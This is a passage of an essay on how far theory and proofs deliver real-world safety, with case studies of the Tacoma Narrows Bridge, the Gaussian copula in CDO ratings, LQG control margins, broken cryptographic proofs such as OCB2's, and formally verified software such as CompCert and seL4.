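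The paper was by Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a young mathematician in Rashevsky's group. They treated a neuron as a switch that either fires or does not. In their diagrams, a neuron fires if it received at least two exciting signals a moment earlier. If neurons A and B each have two connections to neuron C, either can make C fire, so C represents "A or B". If they have one connection each, C fires only if both fire, so it represents "A and B". With connections that stop a neuron from firing, the network can also represent "not". Networks of such neurons can therefore carry out logical reasoning. McCulloch and Pitts admitted that real neurons behave less like switches and that learning changes the connections between them.

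Their networks became a foundation of computing and later of artificial intelligence. Von Neumann used their notation in 1945 to describe the design of an electronic computer, so he had already benefited from Rashevsky's journal when he wrote his warning.

Hoffmann (2018), in *The Dawn of Mathematical Biology*, argues that Rashevsky's efforts were vital. He provided a place for the work. McCulloch remembered presenting his ideas at Rashevsky's seminar in 1941 and meeting Pitts there. Rashevsky also trained people who kept the field going, and three of his students founded its first professional society in 1973, according to the Society for Mathematical Biology's *History of the Society*.

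The ideas in the paper owed less to Rashevsky. As Abraham describes, McCulloch had been trying to write a logic of nerve impulses since about 1929, and had spent much of the 1930s experimenting on the brain. He and Pitts used logic, whereas Rashevsky had used differential equations. Claude Shannon had independently shown in 1938 that the same logic describes electrical switching circuits, so computer designers might have managed without McCulloch and Pitts.

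Even if Rashevsky deserves much of the credit, the benefit went to computing. Biologists did not learn why cells divide from his spherical models of cells, and people remember the 1943 paper partly because it proved useful, unlike most of what the *Bulletin* printed around it. The example gives universities a reason to tolerate theories with no obvious use. It is a much weaker reason to rely on such a theory to prevent a particular danger, because nobody in 1943 could have said which field would benefit or when.

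## When has theory made a practice more dangerous?

Rashevsky's models of the cell did no harm, because nobody relied on them. A theory that people do rely on can cause accidents even when it is correct. Suppose the owner of the bookshelf, who keeps 40 kilograms of books on a board that breaks at 120, learns the theory of bending and concludes that most of the board's strength is wasted. The owner adds books until the load reaches 110 kilograms. The shelf holds, as the theory predicts, but it breaks when a 20-kilogram child climbs it. The old margin of 80 kilograms had protected the shelf against children as well as extra books, although nobody had chosen it for that reason.

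Bridge designers in the 1930s and banks in the 2000s made the mistake of using a theory of one danger to justify cutting a safety margin that had also protected against another.

### Deflection theory and the slender bridge

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from long cables. In the nineteenth century, engineers began running a deep steel framework, the stiffening truss, along the deck to keep it from bending. *Theory and History of Suspension Bridge Design from 1823 to 1940* (1993) cites experience with bridges moving in the wind as a primary reason for adding the truss. The truss also spreads the weight of traffic, and this was the effect that engineers learned to calculate well.

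Their older method, the elastic theory, treated the cable as if it kept its shape when a load crossed the bridge. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan allowed for the change in shape. In his *deflection theory*,

bending in the truss = M − hy − (H + h)v

Here M is the bending that the load would cause if there were no cable, and y is the sag of the cable. H is the horizontal pull in the cable from the bridge's own weight, h is the extra pull from the load, and v is how far the deck sinks. The elastic theory has only the first two terms. The third accounts for a taut cable's resistance to changing shape, which is greater in a heavier bridge because the weight pulls the cable tauter. If H + h is 10 million pounds and the deck sinks 2 feet, the third term reduces the bending in the truss by 20 million foot-pounds.

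H rises with the weight and length of the span, so long, heavy bridges need less truss to carry traffic. Leon Moisseiff, an engineer for the City of New York, translated Melan's work and applied it to the Manhattan Bridge. STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* describes how Othmar Ammann then left almost all the trussing off the George Washington Bridge and relied on weight for stiffness. That worked, but the bridge was very heavy and wide.

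The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was neither. Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had designed it with a truss 25 feet deep, at a cost of $11 million. Moisseiff replaced the truss with solid girders 8 feet deep, and this version cost $6.4 million, according to STRUCTURE magazine.

| Bridge | Opened | Main span (feet) | Depth of truss or girder (feet) | Span divided by depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
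| Williamsburg | 1903 | 1,600 | 40 | 40 |
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 | 25 | 168 |
| Bronx-Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 | 11 | 209 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 | 8 | 350 |
| Tacoma Narrows, replacement | 1950 | 2,800 | 33 | 85 |

The bridge carried only two lanes, so it was unusually narrow, at 39 feet, or 1/72 of the span. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history from the Washington State transportation department, says the design fully met the requirements of accepted theory.

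### What twisted the Tacoma Narrows Bridge?

The deck rose and fell in the wind even while workers were building it, and the bridge became known as Galloping Gertie. It opened in July 1940. According to Griggs (2022), nobody took the galloping as a sign that the bridge was unsafe. On the morning of 7 November, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, the deck was moving up and down 38 times a minute. Then a band that tied the deck to the northern cable slipped, and the deck began to twist 12 times a minute, tilting the road 45 degrees one way and then the other. About an hour later most of the main span fell into the water. The three people whose cars were on the bridge had already crawled to safety.

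Moisseiff had designed the bridge to withstand steady winds of 120 miles an hour. *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), the report of the federal inquiry, found that the bridge could safely resist all the steady forces designers usually considered. It failed because it was extraordinarily flexible, and the usual tests of stiffness "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces". Nobody had realised that the forces which had destroyed much lighter and shorter bridges could affect one of this size. The inquiry did not explicitly blame Moisseiff, but Ammann was not a neutral judge. He had worked extensively with Moisseiff and had used the same theory himself.

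Physics textbooks often attribute the collapse to resonance, in which the wind pushes in time with the bridge's natural rhythm, like a parent pushing a child on a swing. The engineers Billah and Scanlan rejected this account in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks* (1991). Resonance requires an outside force with the right rhythm, but in a 42-mile-an-hour wind, eddies would have broken away from an 8-foot girder roughly 50 times a minute, about four times as often as the deck twisted. According to AIP's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse*, resonance would also have made the twisting peak at a particular wind speed, and a later author, Bernard Feldman, found no such peak.

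In Billah and Scanlan's explanation, the twisting itself produced the force that made it grow. As the deck tilted, it changed the flow of air around it, and the altered flow pushed the deck further the way it was already turning. This is a form of flutter, which aircraft designers had been able to calculate for some wings since 1934. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a simplified version of the mathematics, in which the angle of the deck at time t is

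angle = A e^(kt) cos(ωt), where k = (a − b) / 2

A is the size of the first twist and ω sets the frequency of the swings. Friction in the structure takes energy out of the motion at a rate that depends on b, and the wind puts energy in at a rate that depends on a. As with an aircraft wing, the swings grow at any wind speed that makes a larger than b, even if the wind is steady. When a exceeds b by 0.02 per second, the twist doubles in about 70 seconds, or 14 swings. Engineers still disagree about some details, and WSDOT thinks eddies helped start the twisting.

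Deflection theory has no term for any of this. That would have mattered less if designers had remembered why their predecessors built deep trusses. WSDOT reports that the leading designers of the 1930s blamed the early failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship, so when the theory showed that trusses were deeper than traffic required, the extra depth looked like waste. Four months after the collapse, Columbia professor J. K. Finch published a history of bridges damaged by wind, in which he wrote that such movements were not new and "had simply been forgotten".

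Pressure to save steel and a fashion for long, thin roadways also contributed to the slender deck, according to Invention & Technology's *A Bridge That Didn’t Collapse*. But Moisseiff still had to justify a depth of only 8 feet, and he used deflection theory to do so. Engineers who have studied Eldridge's more expensive design, which had a 25-foot truss, believe that it would still be standing.

Bridge designers kept deflection theory, which still worked for traffic loads, and added wind-tunnel tests. The US government now requires these tests for every bridge built with federal money. The replacement bridge at Tacoma has open trusses and grates in the road that let the wind through.

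### The formula for loans that default together

In 1973 the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a method for pricing options, which are contracts that give someone the right to buy or sell an asset later at a fixed price. The method used mathematics that physicists apply to the random motion of dust particles. Banks began to hire "quants" who could do such calculations, many of whom had doctorates in mathematics, physics or engineering. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) describes how universities were teaching the methods in new master's degrees by the 1990s. Some older specialists were unimpressed, and one complained to MacKenzie that quants had "never gone out to collect any money" from a borrower (*The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, 2011).

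Banks wanted to know how likely many loans were to default at once. The probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek worked out an answer between 1987 and 1991. Around 2000, David X. Li extended it with a tool actuaries had used to model how the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying. The result was the *Gaussian copula*, a formula for the chance that loans default together.

The formula gives each borrower a random score from a bell curve, and the borrower defaults if the score is too low. For a loan with a 5 per cent risk, the cut-off is −1.645. The simplest version calculates the score as

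score = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × E

where S is a random number that all borrowers share, representing the state of the economy, and E is a separate one for each borrower. The correlation, ρ, determines how much the shared part matters. For two loans with a 5 per cent risk each, the results are:

| Correlation | Chance that both default | Chance that the second defaults if the first does |
|---|---|---|
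| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.71% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 3.2% | 64% |

Now suppose a bank pools the two loans and sells two securities. The owner of the junior one loses money if either loan defaults, while the owner of the senior one loses money only if both do. If the correlation is zero, the senior security has a 0.25 per cent risk of loss, compared with 5 per cent for each loan. If the correlation is 0.9, its risk is 3.2 per cent, so it is not much safer than the loans.

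### How risky mortgages became AAA

Banks did this twice with American mortgages. They pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on them in layers, rated from AAA, the safest, down to BBB and below. Then they pooled BBB layers from many deals into a *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO), most of which was also rated AAA. The second step makes sense only if the BBB layers seldom fail together. Standard & Poor's (S&P) assumed a correlation of 0.3 between them, and Moody's used a similar figure. Little data existed on mortgage securities, and one of MacKenzie's interviewees said S&P partly followed its existing practice for companies in the same industry. Another thought a correlation of 0.5 would have made these CDOs unprofitable.

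The companies in an industry have many separate troubles, which average out in a pool. A BBB layer already drew on mortgages from all over the country, so local troubles had mostly averaged out before it went into a CDO. The remaining risk was a nationwide fall in house prices, which would hit every layer at once. In about 2006, some specialists at one rating agency calculated the correlation from the mortgages themselves and got about 0.8. They never wrote up the result. They had done the calculation out of curiosity and knew their method was simple, and another group was responsible for rating these CDOs.

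We can use Vasicek's formula to see how much the difference mattered. S&P assumed that a BBB layer had a 0.488 per cent chance of defaulting within three years. In a large pool of such layers, the chance that more than half default is about one in 800,000 if the correlation is 0.3, and about one in 500 if it is 0.8. MacKenzie compares S&P's assumptions with what had happened by July 2009 to securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) and issued from 2005 to 2007:

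| Rating | Assumed to default within three years | Had defaulted by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

These are the ingredients of the CDOs. Over 80 per cent of the CDOs issued in 2007 defaulted. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated the losses on CDOs at $290 billion.

Correlation was probably not the only error, because even a correlation of 0.8 should have made the BBB result very unlikely. The agencies had estimated the risk of each security from records that covered only one mild recession and years of rising house prices. The copula did account for joint defaults, but the agencies put a bad number in it, whereas the deflection theory used at Tacoma did not account for the wind.

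The ratings did reduce safety margins, though, because banks could hold much less capital against highly rated securities. The market also lost its most careful buyers, the investors in BBB layers, who had traditionally examined the mortgages closely. By 2005–06 CDOs were buying about 90 per cent of those layers, and CDO managers would accept poor-quality mortgages to complete a deal. The earlier buyers had helped to restrain careless lending, which the copula does not account for. MacKenzie considers it plausible, though unproven, that CDOs contributed in this way to the defaults that ruined them.

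### Did the bankers believe it?

In *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) blamed Li's formula for bringing down the financial system and reported that people had largely ignored warnings about its limits while it made them money. In *A device for being able to book P&L*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) have unusually good evidence of what the formula's users thought of it, because they interviewed eight quants before the crisis. Of the five who gave an opinion of the formula, four disliked it, including two who had made important contributions to it, and the fifth admitted that it tended to underestimate extreme events.

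They used the standard model anyway because everybody else did. A trader who sold a ten-year deal wanted to count the expected profit at once, because that year's bonus depended on it. Accountants would allow this only if they trusted the calculation, and they trusted the standard model. A quant with a better model would have had to hedge in ways that looked wrong to colleagues, and might have lost money for years before anyone agreed that the model was better.

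These quants mostly dealt in corporate debt, and their losses did not threaten their banks. The ruinous losses came from mortgage CDOs, whose makers often did no correlation analysis of their own. They could download S&P's software and check whether a planned deal would get an AAA rating. Two interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still let a deal get the rating, usually the riskiest ones.

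Some people did believe the ratings. In 2006 a group of traders at Morgan Stanley bet $2 billion that BBB mortgage layers would fail. To pay for holding that bet, they sold insurance on about $16 billion of AAA layers of CDOs, which were made largely of the same kind of BBB layers. They were right about the mortgages, but the AAA layers they had insured lost value too, and the traders lost $9 billion.

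MacKenzie and Spears think it unreasonable to blame the formula itself, since its effects depended on how organisations used it. Griffin and Tang support this view in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* They studied 916 CDOs and found that the direct results of a rating agency's model were more accurate than the ratings the CDOs received. Firms paid the agencies to rate their products, so the agencies had a motive to be generous.

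Incentives can't be the whole explanation either. Agencies also rated CDOs made from pieces of other CDOs of company debt, for similar clients and with the same kind of formula. But for those deals, one group handled both stages and analysed all the underlying debts together, which made the deals less attractive, and that market stayed far smaller. Bankers had plenty of reasons to want AAA ratings on risky mortgages, but to get them they needed a calculation that an agency would accept, and the copula with a correlation of 0.3 provided it.

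### When many people use the same model

Unlike the wind at Tacoma, which was the same however many engineers used deflection theory, market prices depend on how many traders use a model. Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment firm, run by Merton and Scholes among others. It bet that the prices of similar assets would move closer together, and spread its money over many bets that had rarely lost at the same time. Other firms had made many of the same bets. When some of them sold in the turmoil after Russia defaulted in August 1998, the prices moved further apart, so the other firms with those bets lost money and more of them sold. As a result, bets that had little in common except being held by the same firms lost money at the same time. MacKenzie writes in *Arbitrage* that the fund came to the brink of bankruptcy before a group of major banks recapitalised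 it. Past prices had been a poor guide to this danger because they were recorded when fewer firms held the bets.

Users of the Gaussian copula had a smaller crisis of this kind in May 2005. Many hedge funds had made a trade that would hold its value if companies in general became more or less creditworthy, but not if only one or two got into trouble. Then S&P downgraded General Motors and Ford. One large fund apparently began exiting the trade, prices moved against the others, and they tried to exit too. On some days the banks' standard models could not match market prices at any correlation, but the banks kept using them.

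## Do mathematical guarantees hold in real systems?

Moisseiff could calculate that his bridge would carry its traffic, but nobody had proved that it would stay up. In other fields, mathematicians have proved that certain controllers keep machines stable, certain codes resist attack, and certain programs do what their designers specified. Each of these proofs guarantees that the system will meet its specification if the proof's assumptions hold.

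As with the bookshelf, a guarantee can break because an assumption is false (a weak board) or because the specification omits something that matters (the screws in the wall). It can also break because the real thing does not match the model, for example if someone has drilled a hole through the board for a cable and the formula describes solid wood. The mathematics is correct in all three cases. (A proof can also contain a mistake, and then there was never a guarantee.)

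### Keeping machines stable

A governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning weights swings outwards and partly closes the steam valve. Some governors instead made the engine surge, with its speed swinging up and down by more each time. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell explained why in *On Governors*. He wrote equations for small departures from the steady speed, and found that they die away or grow depending on the solutions of an equation such as

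s³ + as² + bs + c = 0

The engine settles only if every solution has a negative real part. For this equation, that means a, b and c are positive and ab is greater than c. If a is 2 and b is 3, the engine settles when c is below 6 and surges when c is above 6. In many machines c rises with the strength of the correction, so a governor that reacts too strongly causes the surging.

Maxwell's test requires the machine's equations. In 1932 Harry Nyquist, who worked on telephone amplifiers at Bell Labs, found a test that needs only measurements. An engineer breaks the feedback loop, sends in a pure tone, and records how large and how late it comes back. The loop normally subtracts the returning signal, but subtracting a tone that is half a cycle late has the same effect as adding it. If that tone also comes back larger than it was sent, the amplifier will usually howl. If it comes back at 0.4 times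 its original size, the engineer could make the amplifier up to 2.5 times stronger before it howled. This factor, called the *gain margin*, is a safety margin against errors in what the engineer believes about the machine.

Around 1960 Rudolf Kalman and others made controller design much more automatic. The designer writes down a model of the machine and a quantity to minimize, such as the squared error plus the squared effort, added up over time. A calculation then finds the controller that minimizes it. A second calculation, the Kalman filter, estimates whatever the sensors cannot measure directly. Engineers called the combination LQG. Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides, *Control System Design*, explain that LQG was popular partly because it was automatic and could handle machines with several inputs and outputs. They add that the controller from the first calculation has good margins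 when the sensors measure everything. The machine then stays stable as long as its motor has at least half the strength assumed in the model, with no upper limit.

### A controller with no margin

Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that the LQG method as a whole has no guaranteed stability margins.

John Doyle proved this with one example, an unstable machine that two variables describe. Let m be the motor's real strength divided by its strength in the model. The machine runs away if

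m > 1 + 1/(fd), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is how heavily the designer penalises error, and σ is how much random disturbance the designer allows for. If both are 60, f and d are both 10 and the limit is 1.01. A motor just over 1 per cent stronger than the model assumes therefore makes the optimal machine unstable. Raising q and σ makes the tolerance as small as we like, although many engineers had thought that such changes made a design less sensitive.

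Kalman's theorem was still correct. It guaranteed optimal control of the machine in the model, but it did not cover machines that differed slightly from the model. Each half of the method also worked well on its own. The weakness appeared only when engineers combined them, so RESI is right to treat composition as a separate research problem.

Doyle advised designers to check the margins of each design. Over the next decade he and others developed *robust control*, which builds the modelling error into the theorem. Suppose that at each frequency the real machine may differ from the model by a fraction of up to e. Then the loop is stable for every such machine if

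T × e < 1 at every frequency

where T is the size of the machine's response to a command, divided by the size of the command. In the example T is 100 for a steady command, so the design can tolerate an error of only 1 per cent. A designer who wants to allow for 20 per cent must keep T below 5, and can have a computer search for a controller that does so. The old guarantee assumed that the model was right. The new one assumes that it is wrong by no more than e, which is much easier to satisfy, though somebody still has to find out what e is.

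### Limits that no controller can escape

Gunter Stein, an engineer at Honeywell, thought that his colleagues had begun to value rigour above physical consequences. Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, a prize lecture, used a result that goes back to Hendrik Bode. Let S be the size of a disturbance with the controller on, divided by its size with the controller off. If p is the rate at which the machine runs away without control, then for any stabilising controller

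∫ ln S dω = πp

where the integral covers all frequencies ω. A controller that reduces disturbances at some frequencies must therefore increase them at others. Stein compared ln S to dirt that a ditch digger can move but never get rid of, and unstable machines start with more of it. In theory the designer could spread the dirt thinly over an infinite range of frequencies. Real hardware does not respond reliably above some limit, so the dirt has to fit below it.

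Stein applied this to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that was too unstable for a pilot to fly without a computer. From Bode's integral, the smallest possible peak in S is about

e^((πp + B) / A)

where A is the highest frequency at which the hardware responds reliably and B is the highest at which the pilot needs good control. For the X-29, p was 6, B was 3 and A was 40, all in radians per second, which gives a peak of about 1.7. To be sure of the margin against delay that the US military normally required, the designers needed a peak below about 1.3. No controller could achieve that with this hardware. The design teams had used optimisation software that hid the problem, and they argued for years about what the others were doing wrong. In the end the X-29 received an exemption, and it completed 374 test flights safely.

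The integral is exact, but the limit it gives is only as accurate as the estimate of A. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer checked the analysis against NASA's detailed models of the X-29. Stein's value of 40 was about right, but he had wrongly attributed the limit to fuselage bending and computer speed. It came mainly from the motors that move the control surfaces and from the controller itself. When Grauer tried the method on a newer supersonic aircraft, the X-59, estimates based on the hardware alone were too optimistic. He concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design, and that engineers should still prefer simulations and direct calculations of the margins.

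Stein's other examples involve false assumptions. Linear control theory assumes that a control surface can move as fast as the computer commands. In February 1989 a prototype of the Gripen, an unstable Swedish fighter, crashed on landing when its control surfaces reached their maximum speed. In notes to the printed lecture, Stein (2003) reports that engineers redesigned the control laws but the aircraft crashed again in 1993 for similar reasons. A second redesign succeeded.

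At Chernobyl the reactor was stable at full power but unstable at low power, so the rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat. On the night of the accident, the operators ran it at 200 megawatts with six to eight control rods in place instead of the required 30, and switched off circuits that would have shut it down automatically. Stein faulted the designers for relying on a rule instead of building hardware to enforce it. An analysis of the reactor at full power did not apply to the conditions in which the operators ran it.

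### What does it mean for a code to be secure?

Unlike natural forces, codebreakers deliberately look for gaps in an engineer's assumptions. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser, now one of RESI's founders, and Silvio Micali proposed a definition of security that accounts for this. In its modern form, the definition is a game in which an attacker chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one of them, picked at random. The code is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

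The definition rules out some plausible codes. In public-key encryption anyone can encrypt a message, so if "yes" always produces the same ciphertext, an attacker can encrypt "yes" and compare the result with an intercepted ciphertext. Secure public-key encryption therefore has to be randomized.

Goldwasser and Micali also built a code that meets the definition. A toy version uses the number 21, which is 3 × 7. To send a 0, the sender squares a random number that shares no factor with 21, divides by 21 and sends the remainder, which will be 1, 4 or 16. To send a 1, the sender subtracts that remainder from 21 and sends the result, which will be 20, 17 or 5. The receiver knows the secret factor 3 and divides the received number by it. A remainder of 1 means 0, and a remainder of 2 means 1. In practice, the number used in place of 21 has hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a fast way to tell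 an encoded 0 from an encoded 1 without knowing its factors.

The proof of security is a *reduction*, which turns any successful attack into a solution of the number problem. Suppose a program could guess the hidden bit correctly 60 per cent of the time, whichever bit it was. To classify a number, we would multiply it by a random square, which disguises the number without changing its kind, and run the program on the result. After a thousand tries with different random squares, the majority answer would almost certainly be right. So if the number problem is hard, no such program exists. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, so its hardness is an assumption.

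Definitions like this have anticipated real attacks. Around 1990, theorists began to consider attackers who could also submit altered ciphertexts and learn something from the replies. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to do this to web servers. An attacker could decrypt a message by sending the server about a million altered versions of it and noting which ones the server rejected as badly formatted. The servers used a format with no proof of security. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published an alternative, OAEP, in 1994, designed with this kind of attacker in mind. This is good evidence for RESI's account, since theorists had described the danger and proposed a remedy before anyone demonstrated the attack.

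### Koblitz and Menezes object

In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in OAEP's security proof. Others soon supplied a new proof for the case that mattered in practice. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes cited this episode in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), arguing that such proofs are often less relevant to real security than they look.

They also objected that many reductions are loose. Suppose a proof turns an attack into a solution of the number problem by running the attack 2⁴⁰ times. If the best known solution takes 2¹¹² steps, the proof rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁷² steps, and a very large computing effort could manage 2⁷² steps. Designers could compensate by using larger numbers, but this slows the system, and people often ignored the loss.

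In 2006 the theorist Oded Goldreich replied that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood the theory's purpose. He argued that rigorous definitions had made it possible to specify what a system should achieve, and that an error in one proof did not justify abandoning proofs. The two sides disagreed more about how much the mathematics should reassure practitioners than about the mathematics itself.

Real systems also give attackers information that the game leaves out. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker can sometimes work out the secret key by measuring how long a computer takes to decrypt messages. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug that let anyone read parts of a server's memory because a widely used encryption library was missing a length check. Neither discovery contradicted a theorem, because the theorems covered only attackers who could not time decryption or read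 the server's memory.

### A standard with a false proof

Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004 as a very fast way to hide a message and detect any change to it. It came with a proof of security, and in 2009 it became part of an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu were studying the proof for educational purposes when they noticed a small flaw. They believed OCB2 was secure and tried to repair the proof, but found an attack instead. Minematsu and Inoue (2018) presented the attack that November in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*.

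OCB2 scrambles each block of a message, M, with a cipher E and a secret mask Δ. It does so in one of two ways:

first method: E(M ⊕ Δ)

second method: E(M ⊕ Δ) ⊕ Δ

The symbol ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, so combining a string with itself gives all zeros. If an attacker can get both methods' outputs for the same block and mask, combining them cancels E(M ⊕ Δ) and leaves the secret Δ. Rogaway had seen this danger and stated a rule against using both methods on the same input, but OCB2 broke the rule. When the receiver decrypted the last block of a forged message, an attacker could make it use the first method on an input that the sender had already put through the second.

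An attacker could forge an OCB2 message using one encrypted message, one decryption and a few simple operations. The forgery always worked, however strong the cipher was. Within three weeks, Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata had extended the attack to read secret messages. The cryptographer Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", and the committee responsible for the standard, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), announced that people should stop using OCB2.

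As with LQG, the fault was in how sound parts were combined. The repair adds one ⊕ to each encryption. The attack does not affect Rogaway's later version, OCB3, but *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* reports a small flaw in that version's proof too. The proof relies on an unstated condition that can fail when the sender's one-time numbers are too short.

### Have the assumptions withstood attack?

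Even when a reduction is correct, the system is secure only if the underlying problem is hard to solve. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for a new US encryption standard, with an attack that took about an hour on a single processor core. Researchers had studied SIKE's underlying problem for more than a decade. RSA, the best-known public-key system, has lasted much longer, but Peter Shor proved in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break it. Governments are now replacing RSA for that reason.

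AI systems found further weaknesses in 2026. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found more efficient ways to factor the numbers behind these keys and to forge signatures. Keys of 1,024 bits were already obsolete, and those of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

A second result concerns the new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which people are adopting to protect against quantum computers. Their security depends on problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A research version of Anthropic's Claude found a better way for a quantum computer to attack them. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security level, so nobody could ever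 run it in this form. A panel of cryptographers expects researchers to improve the attack but does not know whether they can make it practical. The panel found no new attack for ordinary computers, and three companion papers from Anthropic support the security of lattice systems.

The most worrying findings, those behind the US government's announcement of 2 December, remain secret. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate move to the newer encryption. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) says that unpublished results from OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning, and that these differ from the published lattice attack. Zvi does not think anyone has "cracked" the encryption. Outsiders cannot tell which assumption became weaker or by how much.

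AI weakened some hardness assumptions in 2026, but no public result breaks a system that people should still have been using. RESI's statement that its chosen inventions have withstood decades of attack is roughly true of the ideas of public-key encryption and zero-knowledge proofs, but not of every system built on them. It leaves out the systems that failed, such as SIKE, which also had a precise definition and explicit assumptions.

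RESI's case is stronger on how cryptographers handle this risk. They concentrate much of it in a few simply stated problems that anyone can try to solve, and they plan for the possibility that some of those problems will turn out to be easy. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to change algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness. The review panel also recommended combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that one discovery cannot break both. This provides a safety margin against false assumptions, and people who seek proofs about AI would need something similar.

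### Can people prove that programs work?

A program is itself a mathematical object, so it might seem the ideal subject for a guarantee. Consider binary search, a way to find a name in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats. It finds the middle with

middle = (low + high) / 2

Jon Bentley proved a version of binary search correct in his book *Programming Pearls*, but the proof assumed that integers can be arbitrarily large. A typical computer integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. The algorithm finds the middle of a range by adding its lower and upper positions and halving the sum. If those positions are 1.5 billion and 2 billion, their sum is too large, and the machine produces a negative number instead. Joshua Bloch reported in 2006 that Java's standard library had contained this bug for about nine years.

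In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs would never make programs trustworthy. They wrote that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other and use it in their own work. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. They also doubted that anyone could write a full specification for a large program, or keep it up to date as the program changed.

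Much of the first objection no longer holds, because computers can reliably check millions of tedious steps. The social process also took 14 years to find an error in OCB2's short proof. But people still have to know what the computer has checked. Anthropic published its lattice proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that this statement matches the one in the paper. Martin notes that only AI models had made that comparison.

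In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), Tony Hoare, who had developed one of the main methods for proving programs correct, attributed software's reliability to much the same methods that other engineers use: careful reviews, extensive testing, correction of errors in products already in use, and deliberate over-engineering. He thought theory had helped mainly by giving programmers better concepts, and that proof itself had played only a small direct part.

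### Where the bugs were

By the 2000s researchers could prove that substantial programs worked, and could then check the proofs against experience. Xavier Leroy led the development of CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and most of CompCert has a computer-checked proof that the translation preserves the code's meaning.

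In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert against ordinary compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If two versions of the same program gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

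Tests of the CompCert compiler revealed errors in an early stage that had no proof. CompCert could also produce an instruction containing the number −44,432, which did not fit in the 16 bits available, because its formal description of the processor left out this limit. But after about six years of processor time, the tests had revealed no case in which the proved part mistranslated a program. CompCert's guarantee did very well in this comparison, and few others have been compared so directly with unproved rivals on the same tests.

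seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs can use which parts of the machine. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its 8,700 lines of C met their specification. Testing had found 16 bugs in the code, and the attempt to prove it correct exposed another 144. The whole proof effort took about 20 person-years. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of low-level code were correct, although later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some machines. In a US defence project, professional attackers who already controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not break out of it through seL4.

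The hardware assumption turned out to be false for some processors. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel chips that let a program read memory it wasn't allowed to access. seL4's developers had to change the kernel to protect machines with those chips.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reported 16 bugs in three systems that run on several computers at once and had been mathematically proved correct. Eleven were in the unproved code that connected the systems to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools for checking the proofs. None were in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. Some of the bugs could crash servers or make them return wrong results. A sensible team would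 therefore focus its testing on the connecting code and the specification.

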